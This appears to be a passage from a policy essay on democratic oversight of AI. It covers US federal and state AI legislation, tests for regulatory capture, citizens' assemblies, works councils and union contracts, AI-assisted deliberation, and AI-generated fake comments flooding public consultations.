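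Attempts to override state laws altogether have been less successful for the industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists the main ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, and in June a House draft proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years. None of these efforts had produced a statute by late November.

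Federal pressure can stop a state bill without overriding state law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's senate leader opposing an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Nobody has shown that the AI issue decided the primary, but opposing the White House on it evidently didn't keep him from winning.

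### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
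|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for unintended harm to outsiders |

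These proposals are much closer to what voters tell pollsters they want than anything Congress considered in 2025. Passing one will be difficult, because an operator that opposes it needs to block it at only one stage. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes, and the president can veto any that pass. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

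### Telling capture from disagreement

A weak law isn't proof of capture, since a legislator may honestly think that strict rules would drive away jobs or protect nobody.

New York's law meets two of Carpenter and Moss's three tests for capture fairly easily. Early warning of a stolen model is a plausible public interest, and the final text moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Evidence that the industry caused the change is mixed. An investor and a trade group that wanted a weaker bill held fundraisers for Hochul, but so did the bill's supporters, as The American Prospect notes. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports, from unnamed sources, that her proposal went further than the state's technology lobby had requested. She may have been serving other companies, or she may have wanted New York's law to match California's. A single law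 also can't show that policy moves "consistently or repeatedly" in one direction.

Better evidence of capture would include:

- messages in which an official agrees to change a rule in return for campaign help or a job
- a pattern in which officials who receive an operator's money later shift towards its position more than similar officials who don't
- an oversight body that keeps siding with the operators after its own staff have found harm

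The same tests apply to the companies that ask for regulation. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor. It may have won her support with its money or rewarded a view she already held. To tell which, researchers would need to know what she thought before the group spent it.

Public statements are a poor guide to what companies want in a bill. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed slower development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Stigler's answer would be that firms often ask for regulation because they expect it to hurt their rivals more. A limit on how fast capabilities grow could protect whichever company is ahead. The following month, Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s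 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Observers should therefore compare the legislative text companies propose with what their leaders say in public.

Capture could also begin after a law passes. If developers choose and pay the organisations that test their models, a tester who fails a model may lose the next contract. Government evaluators inside a company would avoid that problem, but they might go easy on the company if they hope to work there later. If evaluators sometimes delay a release that a company badly wants, that is a useful sign of independence.

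### Panels that give advice

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually draw people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them briefings from experts, have them discuss the question in small groups, and ask them to vote on recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium held one on AI while it chaired meetings of the European Union's governments. Sixty people met over three weekends and drew up nine messages for European leaders, who had no duty to act on them.

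Taiwan used a faster version that year to deal with fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who answered discussed the problem online in small groups. In July, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to check who was paying for advertisements. The advice became law within months, but the government had asked the question and wanted to act, so the case doesn't show what such a panel can achieve when a government would prefer to do nothing.

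AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They couldn't reply to one another, but software grouped people who voted alike and identified statements that were popular across the groups. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small test model on the public's rules and found that it was about as capable as a model trained on the company's rules, and less biased. The company later added one of the public's principles, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

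The public's role was limited. Anthropic and its partner chose the question and the participants, researchers turned the statements into usable rules, and Anthropic decided what to keep. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about the rules for its models and changed some of them. Meta has held larger forums, where people discuss questions about AI before answering them. In Pateman's terms, these exercises are partial participation at best. No company has promised to follow a result it dislikes, and participants can't penalise a company that ignores them.

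Some direct votes are binding. NDTV Profit reports that 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres in the 2026 elections. Residents could decide because operators need land, power and local permission, which gives a town leverage that a survey panel lacks. A town can use this leverage to refuse a data centre, but not to make the company test its chatbot or release the logs of a housing system.

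### Binding power at work

German works councils, which employees elect, have some binding power over AI. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has had a right to an outside expert, although it must agree with the employer on who the expert is and what they cost. Access to an expert solves part of the problem Yugoslavia had, where workers had seats on a council but managers understood the business better.

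The right has gaps. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed and so wasn't monitoring them. A system can therefore change how people work, or reduce what they learn, without triggering the council's strongest right. Fewer than half of German employees have a works council.

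American workers have to win such rights in contracts. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The contract that followed barred studios from making writers use AI and from treating AI-generated text as source material in a way that would reduce writers' pay and credit. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. The writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people.

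Contracts can also be enforced. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by introducing two AI tools without the notice and human oversight it had promised. Unlike the tenants, the journalists could notice the breach, because the tools appeared where they worked, and could take the case, through their union, to someone with the power to decide it.

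However, works councils and unions answer to their members, so the city's housing clerks might accept guaranteed jobs in return for keeping quiet about a ranking that hurts tenants. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and people without jobs, including many on the housing list, can't bargain through a union or works council.

### AI in the discussion

Face-to-face assemblies are expensive and reach few people. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system called the Habermas Machine could help. Members of small British groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then showed the group the draft with the widest predicted support, members criticised it in writing, and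 the system revised it.

People preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. The mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so this doesn't show that the system is better than a skilled facilitator. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

Organisers have since used AI with far more people. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google software helped sort and summarise the responses. An ordinary meeting could not have handled that many contributions. But the participants had volunteered rather than being selected, and local officials were free to ignore what they said.

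The case for such tools is that they let in people who can't spare three weekends or don't speak confidently in public. They can also translate, and explain long documents to people who find them hard to read. This would help with Bagg's complaint that people with time and resources dominate public meetings. But Germans surveyed by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch were less willing to join deliberation run with AI than deliberation run by humans, and expected it to be worse, so AI could also keep some people away.

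The case against using AI in deliberation is that it may remove the practice that made participation valuable. In DeepMind's experiments with the Habermas Machine, participants never spoke to one another, and the system found the words that opponents could accept. Mill and Pateman thought people become capable citizens by doing this themselves. Nobody has tested whether people who use the Habermas Machine get better or worse at reaching agreement without it.

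The research on learning suggests that the tool's design will matter. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun control talked online, and AI sometimes suggested a more polite or understanding way to phrase a message. People still did the arguing themselves, since they could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Partners of people who got suggestions felt the conversation had gone better, and neither side's views on guns changed. A tenants' board that exists partly to train its members could use AI to translate and take notes but write its own compromises. But a government that wants to hear from a million people once may reasonably care more about reach.

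### Flooding the consultation

Many agencies must invite public comments before they make a rule. Anyone can comment, which makes the process easy to abuse. When America's communications regulator proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed the repeal had submitted another 7.7 million.

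Those comments were fairly easy to recognise because many repeated the same wording, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for poor people. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people who tried to pick them out did no better than guessing. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew them. Today's models write far better, and someone with a stake in a rule could produce a million distinct comments for very little money.

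An agency can require proof of identity, but that discourages people who have reason to fear the agency, and real people can still send letters a company's software wrote for them. It can ignore the number of comments and consider only their reasons, as officials are usually supposed to do, but then the tenants can no longer show that thousands of them care. If the agency uses AI to read the comments, the AI's supplier gains influence over what officials hear. Choosing people by lot is the best protection, since nobody can increase their chance of selection by writing more letters.

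### The two accounts side by side

The table separates participatory bodies that only give advice from those with binding power.

| | Elections | Advisory panels and consultations | Works councils and union contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Nearly all adult citizens | Anyone in an open consultation, or a few dozen to a few thousand people in a panel | Employees in workplaces that have them |
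| Skill needed | Recognising a serious accusation and knowing whom to blame | Weighing evidence and discussing it, often with help from organisers | Bargaining, reading contracts and using expert advice |
| Speed | A vote every few years, then months or years to pass a law | Weeks or months to give advice, with no guarantee of a response | Quick where a council can block a system, slow where workers must first win a contract |
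| Sanction | Removal from office | Embarrassment | Blocking a system, arbitration or a strike |
| How a narrow group captures it | Campaign money, advertising about other subjects, and lobbying after the vote | Choosing the question, the experts or the summary, and flooding open consultations | Controlling information, or buying members' consent at the public's expense |

Of elections, worker bodies and advisory panels, only elections let nearly everyone take part and can lead to rules for every operator. But they work slowly, and the industry has several chances to weaken a law after the vote. Works councils and unions act closer to where a system is used and can check whether an operator keeps its promises, but they protect only some people. Advisory panels are the weakest against a determined operator, though they can tell a willing government what people think after careful deliberation.

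Binding forms of participation also depend on elections. German works councils have their powers because parliament passed a law, and a later parliament added the right to an expert on AI. A city council could do the same for the housing list by giving an elected tenants' board the right to delay a new scoring rule. An independent body would rule quickly if the board and the city disagreed. The tenants could then act in the month a rule changed, without having to persuade the whole city to care about it at the next election.
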